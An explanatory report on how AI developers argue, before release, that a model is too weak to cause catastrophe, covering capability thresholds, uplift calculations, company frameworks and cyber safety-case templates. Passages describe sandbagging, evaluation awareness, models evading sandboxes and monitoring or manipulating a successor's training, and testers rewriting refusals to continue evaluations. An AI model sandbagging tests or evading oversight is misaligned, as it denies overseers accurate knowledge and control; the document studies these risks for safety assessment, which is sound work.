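# Judging before release that an AI model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe

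## What it means to judge a model below catastrophic level

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and sometimes outside testers examine whether the model could cause a catastrophe, either by helping a malicious person or through its own actions. If they conclude that the model is too weak to do so even without safeguards, they can argue that it is safe to release. Researchers call this an *inability argument*. From 2023 on, developers mainly relied on this argument to release their most advanced models.

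*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of safety with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe whether or not anyone has locked it away. Likewise, a model below catastrophic level stays safe whether or not it refuses dangerous requests, even if it runs on an unmonitored server with ample computing power or someone puts its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the internet.

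### Which harms, and by whom

*Catastrophic harm* means harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage. Companies and laws set different thresholds for it. In its first safety policy, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It counted only harm that would not have occurred without the model.

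"AI causes a cyberattack" is too vague to test. Testers need a *threat model*, a specific account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and against which target. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one for cyberattacks, in which a person without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

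When the threat model includes a human attacker, testers want to know the *uplift*, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. If 2 in 100 novices would succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and 5 in 100 would succeed if they also had the model, the uplift is 3 percentage points. *Direct harm* comes from actions the model takes itself, either without being asked or in pursuit of a general goal set by a user. For example, a user might tell a model to earn money, and the model might turn to extortion. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it similarly distinguished deliberate misuse from models acting autonomously against their designers' intent.

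For either kind of harm, a developer can set a *capability threshold*, a written description of the ability at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Beth Barnes described an early one in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023). She led the team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Her team asked whether a model could plausibly copy itself to another server and earn the money to pay for that server without help, assuming that no human resisted.

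### Why developers relied on weakness

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, explicit or implicit, to assure the safety of their models. These arguments were mostly implicit. Lawrence Chan, of the testing organisation METR, made the same observation in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, saying that companies treated low benchmark scores as their justification. They reasoned that a model that does badly on a biology quiz would hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

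Developers usually report such evidence in a *system card*, the document that presents a model's safety tests and their conclusions at release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a typical example, describes tests in which OpenAI gave the model tools and set it tasks that a self-replicating system would have to master, such as loading an open-source language model on a rented cloud account. The model scored 0% across 100 trials. It completed many individual steps, and a few attempts passed the automated grader, but manual analysis showed that they had failed. In one case, for example, the model had built a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it. The same model scored 95% on OpenAI's interview questions for research programmers, counting every question it solved at least once in 100 attempts. The choice of tasks can therefore greatly change how capable a model appears.

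Developers had good reasons to argue that a model was safe because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe. They could run the tests with existing methods, and the models did fail them. The alternatives were also poor. *Safeguards* (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop people from misusing a capable model) existed, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that users had found it easy to get around refusals. Another option was to rely on models to behave well of their own accord, but Barnes said in 2023 that alignment, the effort to give models the intended goals, was not yet good enough to contribute much to safety.

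### The argument in six premises

An implicit argument is hard to check. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write theirs out as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case for an AI model might, for example, cover access through the developer's own servers and lapse if the developer publishes the weights. Clymer and colleagues set out in March 2024 what such a document would have to establish if it were to rest on inability:

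1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if the model were unrestricted.
2. A model that cannot accomplish certain proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training on those very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability to do them.
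5. The model will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.
6. The red team is about as good as real users, and the model itself, at finding strategies.

Of these, only the model's failure after fine-tuning is a plain measurement. Testers train the model, run it on the tasks and count the successes. The others all involve varying degrees of judgement.

No one can measure what is missing from even a long, careful list of strategies, though another team can check its entries. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably overlook some routes, which is why they add the premise about the red team's competitiveness. To support it, a developer has to say who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be. The developer also has to allow for better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks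 its work into steps, because thousands of users will try scaffolds after release and a red team is unlikely to have found the best one. The model itself might also come up with a strategy, and the developer can at least test how well it plans.

A *proxy task* is a safe task chosen so that a model that fails it could not do the harmful task it stands for. Evaluators use proxies because it would be dangerous to let a model try, for example, to build a bioweapon. To test whether a model could survive on the internet by earning money, Clymer and colleagues suggest asking it to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If every dangerous model would pass, then a model that fails is not dangerous, but a model that passes may not be dangerous either. Experiments, such as having people of known skill attempt the task, can lend some support to the link between task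 and harm, but evaluators must also rely on expert opinion. The pass mark is a matter of opinion as well. One of the proxies that Clymer and colleagues list is a score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development, but a model that scores 45% might still be useful to a terrorist.

A test may also fail to show everything a model can do. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best in a test through prompting, tools or further training. For example, testers might give it a web browser for a research task. Clymer and colleagues regarded supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from human demonstrations of the task, as the best available method in 2024. They considered failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, since reinforcement learning rewards successful behaviour but does little to make the model search for it intelligently.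 Even supervised fine-tuning can miss an ability. The demonstrations may be too few or too uniform, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to solve the task in a way that no demonstration shows. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training on purpose.

This last possibility is part of a wider problem called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, for example by picking a wrong answer to a virology question when it knows the right one. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier, although a model may well notice that a company network is fake and still do its best. Barnes warned in 2023 that a model aware of the test might say whatever gets it deployed. Testers can look for hidden ability and measure what they find, but they have to assume that they would have found it if it were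 there. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which fine-tuning works are poorly understood.

The premise about deployment is a forecast. A developer can keep testing the model after release and withdraw it if it starts to pass the tests, but only while the weights are secure. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further and nobody can withdraw it.

To make up for these weaknesses, Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, meaning that the model should also fail easier versions of the dangerous task. This works best with a continuous scale, such as the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (2025) publishes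 data of this kind for software tasks. If an attack would take an expert three months, a model with a one-hour time horizon is far from able to carry it out, at least to the extent that performance on software tasks predicts performance on the attack.

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six premises. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be only about 74% sure that all six hold (0.95 to the sixth power). Without assuming independence, the figure could be as low as 70%. The remaining doubt is not the probability of a catastrophe, because the model may still be too weak even if a premise fails, and a capable model still needs someone or something to put it to harmful use. But Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible ceiling for the probability of catastrophe in a deployment. Six premises at 95% are not enough to establish that, so much of the assurance has to come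 from the margin of safety.

### When the model is no longer too weak

Developers who can no longer argue from inability have to argue that safeguards prevent the misuse, or that the model would not use its ability to do harm. Clymer and colleagues call these control and trustworthiness arguments. (They add a fourth kind for the far future, in which people defer to credible AI advisers.) Both need evidence that a capability test cannot supply. A control argument requires that a red team attack the safeguards and fail, and that the weights stay secure, since a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring. A trustworthiness argument requires that good behaviour in tests carry over to situations that testers never tried, including rare ones. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to lose the inability argument eventually, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive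 work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The first sign of this is *saturation*, when models score so high on a test that it can no longer show that an ability is missing. Transformer's example is LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. A score that high is no evidence that a model is harmless, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

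### From the GPT-4 tests to the company frameworks

The practice began with GPT-4. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, where Barnes's team, later renamed METR, connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether this system, with a little money and a cloud account, could make more money, set up copies of itself and protect itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously.

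The test had gaps when judged against the six premises. The team could not fine-tune the model. To compensate, Barnes recounts, a person sometimes picked the best of several outputs or corrected an invented fact, to see whether the model would succeed without that kind of error. A person also acted as the model's web browser. The team also did not have the final version, which OpenAI said was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Applying the result to the released model therefore required a *developer assurance* about how much the two versions differed. A developer assurance is a statement by the developer about the model or its training that outside testers rely on without checking. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that a reliable judgement would require both further fine-tuning and tests of the final model.

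The team's next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), was more systematic. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a consenting student. They chose tasks they were fairly confident a self-replicating system could mostly solve. The agents completed only the easiest ones. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target. When a model refused a step, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the model continue, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from capable of surviving and replicating on their own. They declined to extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, or to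 rule out that fine-tuning the existing ones would produce much more competent agents.

Companies then wrote the approach into policy. The Alignment Research Center first proposed responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarized it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed in 2023, and Google DeepMind and the developer Magic in 2024. All four frameworks name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds above which the company must do more. A company could release a model below the thresholds with ordinary protection, which made the inability argument a routine step. Buhl and colleagues objected that to show a model is safe, a developer must justify its thresholds as well as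 show that it followed its own framework.

As of late 2026, developers still defend some releases by arguing that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For other dangers, they have dropped this argument and rely on safeguards. Relying on a single check before release has also lost some support. METR (2026), which found AI agents doing significant engineering work inside AI companies, considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misaligned models.

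## Choosing the harms to rule out and where the line lies

No test can show that a model is harmless in general, so testers have to pick particular harms and decide how much ability is too much for each. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. It calls these sets critical capability levels. Because each set is minimal, a model that lacks any one of its capabilities does not reach that level, and testers can concentrate on whichever capability is hardest to acquire.

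OpenAI first filters the candidates. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Testers can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
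4. The harm is new, in that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list for further research, along with autonomous replication, which Barnes's team had looked for in GPT-4.

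The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this approach covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. His objection is strongest against the second condition, which concerns the testers' methods, not how dangerous the capability is. If nobody can yet measure a dangerous ability, it gets no threshold, and a model could have it and still pass every test.

Companies also disagree about which harms belong on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. Google DeepMind still counts harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April 2026 version. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible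 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not include cyberattacks. Two developers can therefore both report that a model is below all their thresholds but have ruled out different harms.

### Who wants the harm and who does the work

Uplift and direct harm need different tests. Testers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. If a model causes harm that nobody asked for, it is not helping anyone cause that harm, so testers look at what the model can do alone.

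In a mixed case, a user names a target and the model does the rest. OpenAI's higher cybersecurity threshold, Critical, covers this case. A model reaches the threshold if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI was still applying this wording in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

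In the mixed case, a malicious person asks for an attack and the model carries it out, which makes the harm direct. Testers can measure the model's ability by running it alone, but to estimate how often attacks would happen, they also need to know how many malicious people would have access. The user's own skill hardly matters any more. If the model succeeds alone in 2 of 100 attempts, a novice's chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 100, a 200-fold increase.

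A model can fall short of the mixed case and still give a lot of uplift. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, to be below Critical. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two stronger models in the family could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. A skilled attacker might put those pieces together. It is also unclear how much human help would take a model out of the mixed case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about the first model it placed at Critical, describes the threshold as breaking into well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to guide only a few steps would fit that description, but not the framework's stricter phrase "without human intervention".

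### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose a person succeeds with probability *p*₀ using existing tools and *p*₁ using those tools and the model. Uplift can be measured as the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. For the novices in the earlier example, whose uplift was 3 percentage points, the ratio is 2.5. If only 1 in 10,000 would succeed without the model, the same ratio gives a difference of 0.015 percentage points.

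To estimate harm from uplift, testers also need the number of people who try and the damage each success does. The expected harm per year is attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers each have a 0.01% chance of success in a year (these numbers are invented). Together they would average 0.1 successes a year (1,000 × 0.0001), or one every ten years. The table shows how that rate changes if a model raises each attacker's chance, and if it also leads more people to try.

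| People who try | Ratio | Expected successes a year | Added by the model | Added deaths a year, at 1,000 per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 (no model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 320 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 650 |

With 1,000 attackers, a ratio of 1.4 adds one success every 25 years and a ratio of 2.5 adds one about every seven. But if a model with the lower ratio also tripled the number of attempts, it would add more than twice as many successes as a model with the higher ratio that left attempts unchanged. An experiment that compares people with and without the model can estimate only the ratio. Developers must estimate the number of attempts from other evidence, such as the history of terrorism, and that estimate is much less certain.

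The harm per success makes an even bigger difference. If each success killed a million people instead of a thousand, every figure in the last column would be a thousand times higher. A model could also make each attack worse, for example by helping the attacker choose a more destructive weapon. If it multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, the number of attempts by 3 and the harm per success by 2, the expected harm would be 8.4 times as high.

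An average chance of success doesn't show how the chance varies among attackers. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are experts with a 1% chance each, and the other 990 are novices with no chance. The expected number of successes is still 0.1. A model that gave each novice a 0.01% chance would almost double that number, but the novices' uplift would be undefined as a ratio because their chance was zero before. A model that helped only the experts, multiplying their chance by 2.5, would add more. It therefore makes sense to have separate thresholds for novices and experts.

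Someone also has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but it is far too strict to check by testing. For the 1,000 attackers above, the ratio would have to stay below about 1.000001, and no trial could detect so small an effect. A developer who adopted this limit would therefore have to argue that the model gives attackers no relevant help.

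### The thresholds as companies and laws word them

The table lists the actor, the baseline and the harm for each threshold. It includes two laws on the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define the harm but not the capabilities a model must lack.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat |
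| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | None stated | For the expert, a highly dangerous new threat; for the model, a regulated or new biological threat |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Not specified | Existing obstacles to large-scale attacks | More attacks, at greater scale |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | The model, with tools or a high-level goal | None stated | New attacks on hardened systems |
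| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers, each with the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Early acceleration of AI research |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | The model as an automated researcher | The pace of progress in 2024 | Progress too fast for human oversight |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
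| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhD graduates | The best AI models of 2023 | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic's models, taken together | The pace of progress without significant AI help | Rapid progress that brings on the other threats |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Depends on the risk | None in the general definition | Severe harm |
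| SB 53 | A person with the model's help, or the model itself | Information already public from sources other than AI models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | A person with the model's help, or the model itself | None in the definition | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI's framework, revised in 2025, has two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them even during development for a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

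For known weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic consider help given to nearly the same kind of person, but OpenAI's threshold is about creating the weapon, while Anthropic's requires that the model significantly help people both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. A model that helped only with production could therefore be above OpenAI's threshold and below Anthropic's.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons within about three months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, set the threshold at significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must now be able to replace a type of specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. There are perhaps a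 few hundred such specialists in the world. A model that only sped up the team's work might have met the February threshold but would not meet the current one.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. In February, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling research work does not necessarily double progress. Under the July version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress.

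In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year brings two successive ninefold gains, or an 81-fold gain. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without them. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI kept it constant, AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count this, because a constant pace need not lead to acceleration.

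This threshold no longer fits the usual practice of testing one model and deciding whether to release it. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, without claiming that any current model met it. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is further off, since it requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

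Google DeepMind groups its critical levels into misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. It later added a second, lower tier, called tracked capability levels, to its announcement page (Google DeepMind, 2025). This tier has applied in certain domains since April 2026. Lower levels give a developer some warning before a model reaches a critical level.

The two laws cover much smaller harms than the companies do. California's SB 53 applies to a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight. The last case would include a user who names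 a target and leaves the model to act alone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered such weapons, as well as crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027.

An attack that killed 300 people would therefore be catastrophic under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt the definition in SB 53. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and handles its legal duties in separate documents. So a model that falls below a company's own line may still pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

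### What to compare the model with

Whether a model is judged safe to release can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model makes an attacker 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the model before it. Each developer can say that its release adds little. But after the fifth release, attackers are about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start (1.2 to the fifth power). A developer who compared the last model with the tools available before the first release would report the full 2.5-fold increase.

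The argument for comparing a model with what is already available is that this isolates what the release changes. If an equally capable model is already on the market with no better safeguards, withholding the new one prevents little harm. Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

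Critics answer that the permitted level of danger then rises with each rival release. They could point to OpenAI's revised framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI thus uses two baselines. To decide whether a model is over the line, it asks whether the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models. But what rivals have released can affect whether OpenAI releases a model that is over the line.

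Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. In a forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic kept some protections that do not depend on what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre for AI governance, notes that the company will maintain at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including filters and access controls. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little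 to the risk from other models. If a comparison with the risk from other models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. It becomes harder to reproduce each year, because a search engine today may answer with the help of a language model, and people in the control group who have used AI for years cannot unlearn what they know. Once every new model clearly beats the tools of 2021, the comparison also no longer shows whether the latest release makes things worse. Developers would do better to report both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a model is and the comparison with current tools to judge what its release would add. The性 second comparison has to account for safeguards, because a model without any adds greatly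 to the danger even if an equally capable rival exists, as long as the rival's developer blocks dangerous requests and keeps the weights secure.

SB 53 compromises by exempting information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The baseline can therefore rise as scientists publish papers, but not when a rival's chatbot gives out the information.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late 2026, proposes that developers share thresholds and argues for standards that do not put more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A common scale would stop each developer from choosing its own comparison. But perplexity measures general ability and is not tied to a particular attacker or harm, so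 developers would still need threat models to determine what a model at a given score could do.

### Whether uplift or direct harm deserves more weight

The case for prioritizing uplift is that people who want to cause mass harm already exist. Testers don't need a theory about whether a model might develop dangerous goals, because even a perfectly obedient model is useful to a terrorist. Uplift can also come earlier than harm from a model acting alone. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. A model that supplies the one step an attacker could not manage may be dangerous long before it can complete the whole chain itself.

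One reason to give priority to direct harm is that it has more opportunities to occur. Few people want to commit mass murder, but a popular model may run as an agent millions of times a day. At 1 million runs a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per run would lead to about 0.37 catastrophes a year, more than in any row with 1,000 attackers in the table above. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real runs are not independent draws with a known probability. Still, a test of a few hundred runs could easily miss a tendency that matters across millions of runs.

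Direct harm by a model can also weaken the defences against other harms. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that the company uses to track all other risks. Anthropic worries that a model AI companies use to build its successor could manipulate the successor's training and the evidence about its safety. A check before public release comes too late to prevent this, because the company is already using the model internally.

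The balance between testing how much a model helps people and testing what it can do alone depends on the domain. Making and spreading a biological weapon still requires someone to do physical work in a laboratory, so help to people deserves most of the attention until models can run the equipment themselves. In cybersecurity and AI research, a model can do nearly every step on a computer, so a tester who measured only how much it helps people would miss much of the danger.

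## Turning each harm into tests that a dangerous model would pass

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, so testers have to turn it into tasks and decide which score would count as dangerous before they can compare a model with it. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues, from GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), published a template showing how a developer could do this for cyberattacks. The template sets out the argument, and the developer supplies the evidence for a particular model.

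A developer who uses the template can split a broad claim into narrower ones, for example by listing the attacks a model might assist, but this works only if the list is complete. The developer can also replace a claim that nobody can check directly with a claim about a test, which works only if the test resembles the real attack. Goemans and colleagues write both assumptions into the template as separate claims so a reviewer can dispute them. They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

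### One branch of the cyber template

A developer who followed one branch from top to bottom would have to defend these claims, each of which depends on the next:

1. The model will pose no unacceptable cyber risk after release.
2. In particular, it will pose no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks, the kinds that defenders already know.
3. It cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
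4. It cannot bring a non-expert up to apprentice level on two sets of safe hacking exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. It stays below apprentice level in every test setting that matters for this attacker.
6. In one of those settings, an automated test with some human oversight, it scored below the apprentice mark.

Goemans and colleagues restrict the testing to conventional attacks because nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer commits to monitoring how people use the model, revising the safety case if a new danger appears, and taking the model offline quickly in an emergency. But harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Even a safety case based on inability therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release.

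The third claim is about risk models, which Goemans and colleagues define as threat models with an actor, a method and a target. Actors range from novices to well-funded states, methods include phishing and malware, and targets range from poorly defended ones to hardened infrastructure. With five of each, a developer would face 125 combinations, so the template requires tests only for the easiest risk models, those that involve the least sophisticated abilities. The reasoning is that an AI model that cannot help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary of the work, describes this inference as very likely, not certain.

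The inference assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models, which is not necessarily true. A model might fail to guide a non-expert through a routine break-in because the non-expert cannot carry out its instructions, and still save an expert weeks of searching through code. A developer should therefore look for the attack that needs the least help from the model, even if it requires a highly skilled attacker. Some attack methods are secret, so a developer may need a government's help to find out which ones are easiest.

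### From exercises to a pass mark

For the scenario in which a non-expert attacks infrastructure, Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a random string, the flag, in a practice system. Anyone who produces the string has solved the exercise, so a program can grade it. Some exercises cover only part of an attack, such as identifying the file that contains a weakness.

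To set the pass mark, testers need to know how people score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that non-experts with a search engine solve an average of 4 out of 40 exercises on finding weaknesses, and apprentices solve 14. The testers set the pass mark at 14, then try the model in three settings.

| Setting | Exercises solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The model works alone as an agent | 6 |
| The model works as an agent and gets hints from a tester | 8 |
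| Non-experts work with the model | 7 |

All three results are below 14, so the claim about finding weaknesses holds. The developer needs to test the model in several settings because attackers can use it in several ways. The trial with non-experts comes closest to the threat, but it is expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. An attacker with some technical skill could also build an agent from the model, which might do better than a person typing questions into a chat window.

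With the model's help, the non-experts solved 7 exercises instead of 4. Under the template, this gain is not uplift because they did not reach the next tier of skill. The apprentices also vary around their average. If the weakest quarter solve 9 or fewer, an agent that solves 8 is nearly as good as some apprentices, and a careful developer would lower the mark. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative marks, because attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the mark, because doubts about the test and the mark then matter more.

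Separate scores for finding and exploiting weaknesses can also mislead. Suppose a model can find the weakness in 20% of systems and exploit it in 20%. If the two abilities are independent, the model can do both in 4% of systems. If the 20% are the same systems in each case, it can do both in 20%. An attacker who does not care which system they break into can try many. With 50 independent targets, even a 4% chance on each gives an 87% chance of at least one success.

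The developer also has to show that each setting was good enough to reveal the ability. In a trial with people, the participants should match the attackers in skill. In an automated test, the testers must have avoided serious errors and tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Modest effort may be enough if the threat is a novice, but a test meant to represent a state's hackers requires the best known methods. Independent reviewers can check the transcripts, and they should also check the choice of exercises, because a company eager to release a model has a motive to pick ones that the model fails.

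### What a failed proxy rules out

Failing a proxy task rules out a model causing a harm only if the harm requires the ability to do that task. For example, a model that cannot recognise a weakness when a tester shows it the right file will not find one in a large system. A model that passes this test may still be unable to search the system, write the exploit or avoid detection.

Goemans and colleagues also describe proxies more loosely, as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability. Correlation is not enough for an inability argument, because a dangerous model can still fail the proxy. For example, if 9 of 10 dangerous models and 5 of 90 harmless ones pass, the correlation is strong, at about 0.73, but one of the 86 models that fail is dangerous. That model might be strong in the skills the attack needs but weak in others that the test requires.

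Failure is more convincing when the task is easier, but newer models soon pass easy tasks. A harder task stays useful for longer, but it may require more skill than causing the harm does, and then a dangerous model can fail it. For example, GPT-5.6's failure against hardened targets was evidence that it was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, but not that it was useless to hackers, and OpenAI still treated it as High in cybersecurity.

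The argument also fails when an attacker can get the missing skill elsewhere. Suppose an attack takes three skills: finding a weakness, writing an exploit and moving through the network afterwards. A model that can only find weaknesses cannot carry out the attack, but it can help an attacker who already has the other two skills or can get them by hiring a specialist or buying software. A failed test can therefore be good evidence that the model would not enable a lone novice to carry out the attack, but poor evidence that it would not enable an organised group to do so.

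OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* gives a harmless example. GPT-6.2 produced protein designs for laboratory tests, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. The proteins showed evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI's models were still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure. A tester who set only that task would have recorded a failure, even though specialised software can make the prediction for the model.

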